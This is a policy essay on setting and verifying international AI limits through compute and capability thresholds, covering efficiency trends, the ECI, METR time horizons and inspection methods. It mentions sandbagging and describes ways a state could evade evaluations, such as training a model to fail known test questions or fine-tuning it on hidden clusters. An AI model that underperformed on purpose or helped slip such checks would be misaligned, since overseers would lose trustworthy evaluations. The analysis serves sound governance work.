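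Someone would have to rule on tokenizer changes and suspected cheating, and Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki doesn't say who. That adjudicator would have to see secrets that developers guard closely even in their own countries. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company let it see confidential evidence but redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions. An international adjudicator could likewise announce only whether a model had passed, but both governments would have to trust the verdict without seeing most of the evidence.

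In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes parts of such an arrangement (Amodei, 2026). He wants evaluators with employee-like access inside AI companies and, as a separate step, coordination with China on AI safety while American export controls stay in place. A loss limit would require combining the two steps, so that each country has evaluators it trusts working inside the other's AI companies.

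Even then, inspectors could measure only the models they knew about. Outsiders may be able to detect the chips and electricity that a secret training run uses, but they can't observe its loss. The states would therefore have to monitor compute as well, and a fixed loss limit would make that harder over time. If training becomes three times more efficient each year, as an estimate cited by MIRI suggests, a loss that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to reach today would take about 10²⁵ in four years. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters to enforce the same limit.

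## Why a fixed compute figure permits stronger models each year

A fixed limit on compute weakens over time because developers keep improving their algorithms and data, so a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP yields a better model each year. Plutonium's critical mass, by contrast, never changes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, a model five years older. It does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

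### How fast the threshold would have to fall

Effective compute expresses such improvements as if they were extra compute. Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. A run of C FLOP that takes place t years after a reference date then has

effective compute = C × gᵗ

Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, put g at about 3, using data on pretraining from 2012 to 2023. MIRI cited an estimate of the same rate. A threshold meant to hold capability constant would then have to halve every

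12 × ln 2 / ln g months

or about every seven and a half months.

Most newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined many benchmarks into one scale, and its main method gave a sixfold gain each year. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher, lead author on MIRI's draft treaty, tracked the least compute that any model had needed to reach each of a series of benchmark scores. Scher found a median gain of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of nearly 60-fold, and expects 20-fold overall. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's guide, guesses tenfold once post-training is included.

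| Estimate | Yearly gain g | Halving time | What a 10²⁴ FLOP run matches after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 7.6 months | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 4.6 months | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 | 3.6 months | 10²⁶ |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 | 2.8 months | 4 × 10²⁶ |

All of these estimates are very uncertain. Ho's 80% interval runs from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, so the threshold might have to halve anywhere from once a year to once every two months. The data are sparse, because developers often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks soon become too easy. GPT-5, for instance, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Compounded over twelve months, that would be a gain of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold. In Scher's results, the compute needed for one score fell about twofold a year, while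 for a slightly lower score it fell almost 30,000-fold.

In one statistical model, Ho assumed that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make progress look as much as nine times faster than it is. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's 2025 estimate is again threefold. Developers also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which exaggerates the gains. Still, a critic who called Scher's method unreliable predicted that the compute needed for one recent score would fall about thirteenfold in a year.

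The right rate also depends on the threshold's purpose. Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. This is the relevant rate if a treaty aims to stop the abilities of today's largest models from spreading. But MIRI mainly fears abilities that no model has yet, and for those the relevant rate is how quickly better methods advance the frontier at a given amount of compute. That rate is harder to measure. Catch-up may be faster, since followers can copy methods and train on the leading models' outputs.

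### What Anthropic disclosed

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many used much less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the statement together with Kaplan's article on loss. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic clarified that the figure includes post-training.

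Kaplan argues that algorithms have improved so fast that total training compute now predicts a model's ability much less well than pretraining loss does. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, even with no limit on the speed of its research.

Biden's executive order used the same figure in October 2023. Three years later, a training run of that size would match a 2.7 × 10²⁷ run that used 2023 methods if g is 3, or a 10²⁹ run if g is 10. The 10²⁷ treaty ceilings that Miotti and Aguirre proposed would have permitted most of the Claude models released in 2026.

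Estimates for the largest models are higher. EconoTimes reported that Sacks put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that this model also used around 10²⁷, based on the company's overall supply of compute. Neither figure contradicts McCandlish, who wrote about "most" models without identifying them or giving a total for the largest. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov argues that McCandlish's statement is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10²⁶. He also points out that the numerical precision of the operations is unclear.

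The compute total for one training run also leaves out much of what it takes to reach the frontier. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A rival with 10²⁶ FLOP but without the results of those experiments might not be able to build the same model.

backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the methods discovered since are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶. That is a hundred times MIRI's proposed ceiling. But if research continued freely, the gap would close in two years at a tenfold yearly gain, or in a little over four at a threefold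 gain.

### What a count of training compute misses

Such a count partly captures reinforcement learning, as long as the rule covers post-training. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a version of which Kaplan used, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. In a November 2026 Shortform post, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic's acceleration may come from the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning, not from AI agents speeding up research.

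Counting these operations doesn't measure how much a model learns from each one. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models reached the same scores on some science and mathematics tests with roughly a tenth of the training compute. Developers can also write better tasks and fix faulty grading, which makes each attempt more useful without adding to the total. A count limited to pretraining, as Heim and Koessler proposed, would exclude these operations altogether.

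The count excludes inference. A commenter on Scher's post gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which, with the same training compute, scored about 50 on a general index when it reasoned before answering and 41 when it didn't. The cost of inference offers some protection when a task requires a lot of it. But for tasks that models can already do, the cost is so low that it would hardly deter anyone who could use one of those tasks to cause a catastrophe.

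A distilled model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train its teacher, the model whose outputs it learns from. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train, according to Epoch AI. A treaty could add the teacher's compute to the student's total, but then a small run that used a few outputs from a 10²⁶ FLOP model would count as a run above 10²⁶. Since people publish so much text written by AI, a strict version of this rule could cover almost every new language model.

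Distillation lets developers reproduce existing capabilities with less compute, but does not by itself take them beyond the best teacher model available. If distillation explains most of the rapid catch-up, a ban on large training runs would also cut off the supply of stronger teachers. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, so developers below the compute ceiling could still learn from those unless the treaty also restricted distillation.

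Better data can also make a model stronger without raising its compute total. That total depends on the number of tokens, not their quality, so a page of mathematics takes as much compute as an equally long page of spam. Anson Ho suspects that better data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. Developers have moved from largely unfiltered web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. A tenfold yearly gain implies that efficiency grew a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models' algorithms don't look that different. Better data would help explain this. Ho isn't sure it explains enough, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress. A rule can include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, as the European Commission's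 does, but it can't measure the judgement used to choose that data.

### Slowing the drift by restricting research

An agreement could restrict research into better methods, as MIRI's draft would. To keep the effective compute permitted by a fixed threshold from growing more than tenfold over five years, the restrictions would have to hold g below about 1.6. The lowest central estimate in the table is 3, so they would have to cut yearly progress by well over half on a logarithmic scale.

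Someone would first have to define the research in question. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that would substantially slow progress even if companies relabelled their work, and that reasonable experts would usually apply the same way. They note that counting everything AI companies do would meet these conditions, but prefer a narrower definition that leaves room for safety work and outside access to models. In doubtful cases, they would rather restrict harmless work than let capabilities research through.

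They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible, which may be reasonable for slowing down large companies but is risky for a treaty that has to last. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared training methods using runs of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a single H100 at peak speed can perform in about 17 minutes. Inspectors who only monitored large clusters would miss such work. However, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many improvements look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Researchers therefore have to test them in bigger runs, which inspectors are more likely to find.

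Such restrictions, like a loss limit, would need trusted evaluators inside rival laboratories. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes figures they could monitor, including how a company divides its compute and how much of its research is done by AI. But evaluators could not watch researchers if a government had moved them to an undeclared site.

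### Whether large runs still come first

A fixed threshold might remain useful if the most capable models still came from the largest runs. Mythos Preview is some evidence for this. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates from a graph that Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher on Anthropic's version of the ECI than a model released two months earlier, a gain that had previously taken about half a year. Greenblatt thought larger or better pretraining was a substantial cause. But Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and kept the details secret, so outsiders can't tell how much came from additional compute.

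GPT-5 is a clearer case on the other side. It used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to a September 2025 article in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* collection, yet it scored 150 on the ECI against GPT-4.5's 137. According to the article's title, GPT-6 "probably won't" repeat this, so the reversal may have been temporary. Even so, this case and Anthropic's disclosure mean that regulators can't assume a smaller run has produced a weaker model.

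A related argument is that new methods most help the developers with the most compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated efficiency gains to the largest training runs and attributed 91% of them to two changes. One was the move from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the transformers behind today's language models. The other was the better balance of parameters and data that Hoffmann and colleagues found. Both help more as compute grows. In one comparison, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If future advances follow the same pattern, a ceiling on compute would also limit how much developers gain from them. Conversely, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that hardware restrictions may be far less effective if researchers can make substantial advances without much compute.

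The evidence for this pattern is suggestive but thin. Gundlach's team extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude, did not account for post-training and relied on other studies for its estimate of the gains from better data. Some advances don't depend on scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of layer normalization, which sped up the much smaller networks of 2016 and is still common. Anson Ho observes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Even at the 2.23-fold yearly gain that Ho derives from Gundlach's results, a threshold would have to halve about every ten months to keep pace.

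If leading developers do benefit first, regulators get some warning. A laboratory limited to 10²⁴ FLOP would need about three years to match a 10²⁷ FLOP model if training efficiency rose tenfold a year, or a little over six if it rose threefold. Governments could use that time to test the larger model and lower the threshold. If everyone obeyed a ban on training above the threshold, however, nobody would train at 10²⁷ FLOP. A dangerous new ability would then first appear in a run at or below the threshold, and governments would have had no larger model to test for it beforehand.

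## Setting a threshold by measured capability

A rule can set its threshold by what a model can do, regardless of how much compute its developer used. Better algorithms don't loosen this kind of rule. If the threshold is the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, a model with that ability crosses it whether its developer used 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ FLOP. But someone has to decide which ability counts, how to test for it and what result is too high. Existing proposals set the threshold at a specific dangerous ability, the length of task a model can complete, or a combined score from many tests.

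### Named abilities

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to define thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable without further safeguards. They could base these on capability, estimated risk or other measures. Koessler and colleagues noted that companies were increasingly using capability thresholds, but that it was unclear whether these kept risk acceptably low. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter from September 2025, asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026.

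The companies define their thresholds in words rather than numbers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry report on how large developers test their models, gives a typical example: the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To find out whether a model has reached such a threshold, developers ask experts how an attack might unfold and then choose among three kinds of test.

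The least demanding test compares the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer can usually stop there. Otherwise, testers can pick an obstacle that experts think holds most attackers back, such as a lack of practical laboratory skill, and check whether the model helps novices overcome it. The most demanding test simulates much of an attack. Novices attempt tasks that stand in for the attack's core steps, some with the model and some without, and the developer compares their success rates.

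Even the results of a simulation have to be interpreted. Suppose that 10 out of 100 novices succeed without the model and 18 out of 100 succeed with it. The difference is about 1.6 standard errors, which by the usual convention is too small to rule out chance. But if it is real, the model has increased the number of successful attackers by 80%. One developer could defensibly report that it found no significant help, and another that its model had crossed the threshold.

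Results also depend on how hard testers work to bring out what a model can do. In data from Pimpale and colleagues, better tools nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on software problems. A model can also score low because it refused to answer or because it deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check for both.

Koessler and colleagues would make the cut-off less arbitrary by working backwards from harm. A regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, as British nuclear regulators do when they call a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable for a member of the public. Experts would then model how an AI system could lead to the harm and estimate the capability at which the risk would exceed that level. This order is sensible, but the estimates from the modelling are so unreliable that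 Koessler and colleagues would use them to inform capability thresholds, not to determine them.

Legislators have also tried to set thresholds by ability. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill before the US Congress, would set its threshold partly by listing "precursor" traits, and critics object that the list would cover existing systems. Any ban of this type runs that risk, because its drafters have to describe abilities that lead toward a system nobody has built, and today's models may already have some of them. Broad wording does less harm in a company's framework, where crossing the threshold usually leads to safeguards or more testing, than in a law that makes the system illegal.

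### The length of a task

A time horizon puts a number on ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, defines it as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task. They then run the model on the tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success is

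P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and β describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work in human hours, so a model with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in minutes.

The 50% is a choice, and it matters a great deal. Take a model with a horizon of eight hours and an illustrative β of 0.6:

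| Success rate required | Longest task that qualifies |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 80% | 1.6 hours |
| 99% | about 2.4 minutes |

Someone worried about an attacker who can keep trying would set the success rate low, but a higher rate makes more sense for an attack that has to work the first time.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the best public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would reach a limit of one working month, or about 167 hours, in less than ten months.

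METR's estimates also change when its researchers change the tasks or the analysis. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The changes in models' estimated horizons came mainly from the new tasks and random noise. By March, the best models were completing so much of the collection that results had become more sensitive to how researchers analysed them, according to METR (2026). Correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut equals only about five weeks of progress at the present rate, so it hardly affects a forecast. But it would lower a model's measured horizon from 12 hours to 9.6, which would put the model below a legal limit of 10 hours.

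Harder tasks help measure capability only where researchers can score the answers. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the abilities relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

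These results are more reassuring about the models than about how well we can measure them. A program can check whether code runs, but only an experienced researcher can judge whether a proposed evaluation is worth carrying out, and researchers may disagree. MIRI worries about an automated AI researcher, which would presumably need this kind of judgement, so a threshold meant to guard against that would depend on the tests that are hardest to score.

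### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Benchmarks usually last only one to three years before the best models score close to the maximum, Epoch AI says. Its index, the ECI, joins old and new benchmarks into one scale so that people can compare models that never took the same tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the statistics, which come from item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. The expected score of a model on a benchmark, as a fraction of the maximum, is

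s = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty (145.4) but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. For a model with a capability of 150, α(C − D) is 0.08 × 4.6 ≈ 0.37 on WeirdML and 0.21 × 4.6 ≈ 0.97 on ARC-AGI, so the model should score about 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI.

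Turning the formula around gives a capability from a score:

C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

A score of 72% on ARC-AGI implies a capability estimate of 145.4 + 0.94/0.21, or about 150. One more percentage point would add only 0.2 to the estimate. But going from 98% to 99% would add more than 3, so a few lucky answers near the top of a benchmark can raise a model's estimate a lot.

Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the capabilities by finding the values that best fit the whole table of scores. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

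The capability scores have wide margins of error. In a table covering models up to December 2025, Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4, and GPT-5.2 a score of 152, with a range from 149 to 157. Both central estimates would have fallen below a limit of 155, but both ranges extend above it, so neither developer could have been confident that its model was under the limit.

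A legal limit would also need a fixed scale, and the ECI doesn't have one. Epoch AI warns in *Epoch Capabilities Index* that scores can shift slightly when new data arrive, even for models whose own results are unchanged, and that the two reference points may be revisited. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a change to the statistical method. Epoch AI has also rescaled the index, on which GPT-5 originally scored 2.7. A treaty could freeze one version, but its benchmarks would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. Adding new benchmarks would solve that problem but give whoever chooses them some influence over which models are above the limit.

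Epoch AI says that a specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. A model that was excellent at designing viruses and poor at everything else could score far below a limit on general capability. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and a treaty would probably need a separate index for each danger it covers.

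A deeper objection is that the distances on the scale may not mean anything. Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the S-shaped curve in the formula determines them. Researchers choose that curve by convention, and other curves that would space the models differently can fit the same data equally well. So a ten-point gain at 100 may not be the same improvement as a ten-point gain at 140. Time horizons have the same problem. Lewis points out that if ability grew in proportion to the horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress before Opus 4.5.

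Lewis accepts that such scores can usually put models in roughly the right order. This makes the objection much weaker for a threshold, which only has to separate models above a level from models below it. Examiners can likewise fail students below a pass mark without having a unit of mathematical ability. The distances between scores do matter when someone uses them to choose the pass mark.

### Where a limit of 205 comes from

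ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, does just that. The post, which appeared on the forum LessWrong in November, asks AI companies to commit to spending a quarter of their compute on safety by the time models reach 205, and more after that. For comparison, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174.

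The quarter comes from nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for at least 20–30% of capital costs. The 205 comes from comparing disasters. ptd puts the damage from the worst nuclear accident, Chernobyl, at $700 billion and the damage from the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3–6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the theft scored 169. ptd then assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points, because 5 points once corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. An AI attack as costly as Chernobyl would then become possible at roughly

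169 + 5 × log₂(700/6) ≈ 203 to 169 + 5 × log₂(700/3) ≈ 208

ptd calls the assumption about doubling heavily simplified and inaccurate, and the answer depends almost entirely on it. If danger doubled every 3 points, the same sum would give 190 to 193, and if it doubled every 10 points, 238 to 248. Epoch AI observed the link between its index and time horizons when it launched the index, and nothing ties either of them to dollars of damage.

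In the post, ptd is open about wanting something that companies might accept. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model puts AI that outperforms top experts at about 210, and ptd concedes that asking for only 25% just before that point "seems like a bad joke" compared with stricter plans. ptd hopes to set a precedent for a more sophisticated pause. Feasibility therefore partly influenced the choice of figure, as it did with 10²⁵ FLOP.

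### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

Anthropic has had to apply a capability threshold to its own research. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the threshold's two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to be advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the speed-up is plausibly attributable to AI automating the work, rather than to more compute or other inputs.

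Testing the first condition requires a measure of capability and a baseline. METR assessed Anthropic using the company's internal version of the ECI. According to Cotra, capabilities advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025 and the uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. The threshold of 2 is well inside that range, so the measurement alone doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed it.

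Lewis's objection applies fully here. A doubled rate is meaningful only if a point on the index represents the same gain in both periods. If newer benchmarks spread strong models further apart, or a different curve would place them closer together, the ratio between the two rates changes even though the models stay in the same order.

On the second condition, METR concluded that AI automation probably accounts for most of the continuing acceleration. Anthropic had the reasons redacted, so outsiders can't weigh them against nostalgebraist's suggestion that a shift to large-scale reinforcement learning explains the acceleration instead. The condition is easier to meet because the policy says "plausibly attributable", which is a much lower standard than proof.

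Anthropic stated in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, Cotra read the published version of the report and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report. Both put the company close to the threshold, so they disagreed only slightly. But if a rule takes effect when a company crosses the threshold, someone has to decide whether it has, and here the answer would depend on who was entitled to decide.

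The factor of two was also only one way to express the change. Cotra measures progress in effective compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, efficiency has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. Finding more efficient methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of the efficiency factor, or about four- to ninefold. Cotra guesses about tenfold, because easy discoveries also run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve. A policy could have set its limit on any of these quantities. A threshold of "five times faster research labour" would have sounded far more permissive than "twice the progress" but would probably have taken effect earlier.

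### Using compute and capability together

A capability threshold is more directly related to harm than a compute threshold, and improvements in efficiency don't make it less effective. Its main drawback is that developers can't run a full set of tests until the model exists, and by then somebody could steal it. They can get early signs during training by measuring how well the model predicts scientific or technical text, but the Frontier Model Forum cautions that benchmark results may be uninformative before fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning also adds abilities late in the process.

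Koessler and colleagues therefore keep compute as the first filter and use measured capability to decide whether the developer must add safety measures before a release or another high-stakes step.

In such a system, a model trained with slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP might need only the cheap comparison with an older model, and if it scored lower, its developer could stop testing. A stronger model would be tested on particular skills and, if necessary, in a simulated attack. Setting the compute threshold too high does the most harm, because dangerous models then go untested, and this becomes more likely as smaller runs produce better models. Regulators would still have to lower the threshold over time, but each revision would change which models are tested without changing what is forbidden.

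In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose restricting how companies use their compute and adjusting the restriction according to measured capability. Each company would have to use, for example, at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety work that it publishes. The government would track capabilities with an index such as the ECI, preferably including private benchmarks that companies can't prepare for, and adjust the percentages if models improved too quickly.

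They also suggest limiting how capable a model companies may use to automate AI research. Their best guess is a rule that companies could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. An auditor would need to check a date and how the company used the model, but not whether its capability score was 174 or 176. The drawback is that the permitted capability would rise automatically as more models reached nine months.

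None of this would satisfy MIRI, which wants to prevent dangerous models from existing at all. Test results could still help to justify a ban on training above a certain amount of compute. Suppose that evaluators had tested many existing models and that the smallest run to produce a particular dangerous ability had used C FLOP. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year and the parties revise the limit every t years, the limit would have to be no higher than

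C / gᵗ

With C at 10²⁵ FLOP, a threefold yearly gain and a revision every two years, the threshold would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to MIRI's ceiling. With a tenfold yearly gain, it would be 10²³. The parties would want to set it lower than that, because a smaller run that nobody has tested may already be enough to produce the capability. The method also works only for capabilities that some model already has, so it could inform a limit aimed at biological weapons much sooner than one aimed at superintelligence. Each government would also have to accept the tests used to set C, including tests of its rival's models.

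## Whether rival states could trust each other's capability results

Suppose two rival states agreed not to build a model that could guide novices through making a biological weapon, and agreed on a test and a maximum score. Each would want proof that the other had no such model. Baker and colleagues call the inspected state the Prover and the inspecting state the Verifier. The Verifier has to know which models the Prover has, confirm it is testing the right ones, bring out their full abilities, and get a result without learning the Prover's secrets.

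A Prover who wants to cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect, so an inspection system is about as good as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch a swapped model 95% of the time but a hidden model only 30% of the time, they have about a 30% chance of catching a determined cheat.

### Finding and identifying the models

Testing the models that a country's companies sell would miss the most important ones. The leading companies have unreleased models that are stronger than their public ones, and a government could keep a model for espionage and never let outsiders use it. A model is also easy to hide. At one byte per parameter, a 400-billion-parameter model takes up 400 gigabytes, which fits on a single disk.

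Baker and colleagues would therefore look for models by tracking the computing used to produce them. Organisations would declare their large clusters and what they ran there, including model weights (the values of the parameters), data and training code. Inspectors would then check that the declarations were accurate and complete. So the two states would still have to monitor compute under a capability limit, as they would under a loss limit.

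These verification methods are meant for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, so they could also miss fine-tuning, which has often taken only about 1% as much compute as the original training. A state could let inspectors test a harmless model, then fine-tune a copy on virology data using a cluster too small for them to monitor.

Inspectors also need to know that the model they test is the one in use. A developer can bind itself to a model with a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from the weights. The code doesn't reveal the weights, and it prevents the developer from later passing off different weights as the same model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a particular reply came from the committed model. The company suggests that such proofs could help verify limits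 on the pace of AI development.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives figures for a test on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. One H100 could prove about 110 tokens per second, and checking the proof of a 1,024-token request took about 17 seconds. At that speed, proving every answer in a test of 1,000 tasks, with 10,000 tokens each, would take

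10⁷ tokens / (110 tokens/s) ≈ 91,000 s ≈ 25 hours

on a single chip. This is cheap enough for an inspection. It is far too expensive for everyday use, because the proofs multiply the computing needed by about 72. Inspectors could instead demand proofs for a random sample of past replies, if the developer had kept the necessary records. If a different model had written 1% of the replies, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of

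1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The prototype has gaps that a hostile state might exploit. Its makers formally proved the protocol's security, but as Pogorelec explains, they don't promise that the formal version, the paper and the running code match. The proofs also provide no information about a model that the developer never committed to.

### Secret questions for a secret model

A developer close to a capability limit wants a low score, and if it knew the questions it could train the model to get them wrong. The Verifier therefore has to keep them secret. But the Prover won't want to run unknown questions on its best model, because they might be designed to extract information about it. In tests for biological weapons, good questions about what holds attackers back would also show a rival how much the question writers know about making such weapons.

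Confidential Computing, a security feature of some chips, could in principle satisfy both sides. They first agree on a program to run the test, and both can read its code. The Prover then supplies the model and the Verifier supplies the questions, both encrypted so that only this program can use them. The chip runs the program, releases the result and signs it to confirm that the approved program produced it. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this kind of confidential safety testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-technology group.

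The Prover can limit what leaks by releasing only a pass or a fail for each question. A thousand results contain at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is far too little to reveal 400 gigabytes of weights. Flaws in the chips put the weights at greater risk. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions of Confidential Computing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. A government would have even more reason to distrust chips that its rival had designed.

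Several researchers therefore propose building special facilities. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose installing narrow-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centres and creating a separate data centre, possibly on neutral ground, that both sides have verified. This separate centre would run computations on secret material without revealing the material. Baker and colleagues describe small clusters that both sides help to secure, which can take in a lot of information but release little more than a verdict.

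Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. This April, Harack (2026) argued in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, and although they outline a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, they think states could probably get around the hardware-based methods until researchers make substantial progress.

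### Drawing out what a model can do

Even in a perfectly secure facility, it would still be hard to find out what a model can do. The best testers read a model's answers, change their instructions, give the model better tools and sometimes train it further. They can't improve their approach much if they see only "fail", but if they see the full answers, they may learn things the Prover wants to keep secret. With enough answers, the Verifier could even train its own model to imitate the Prover's. Limiting what testers see helps protect the model but makes a low score less reliable.

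Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents might do this kind of testing inside the sealed facility, since confidentiality is harder to maintain with human testers. Scher and Thiergart also consider an AI evaluator that both sides trust, but say it would require favourable developments in AI. Each state would have to believe that the evaluator did not favour the other, and checking this would require another test of capability and behaviour, with the same difficulties.

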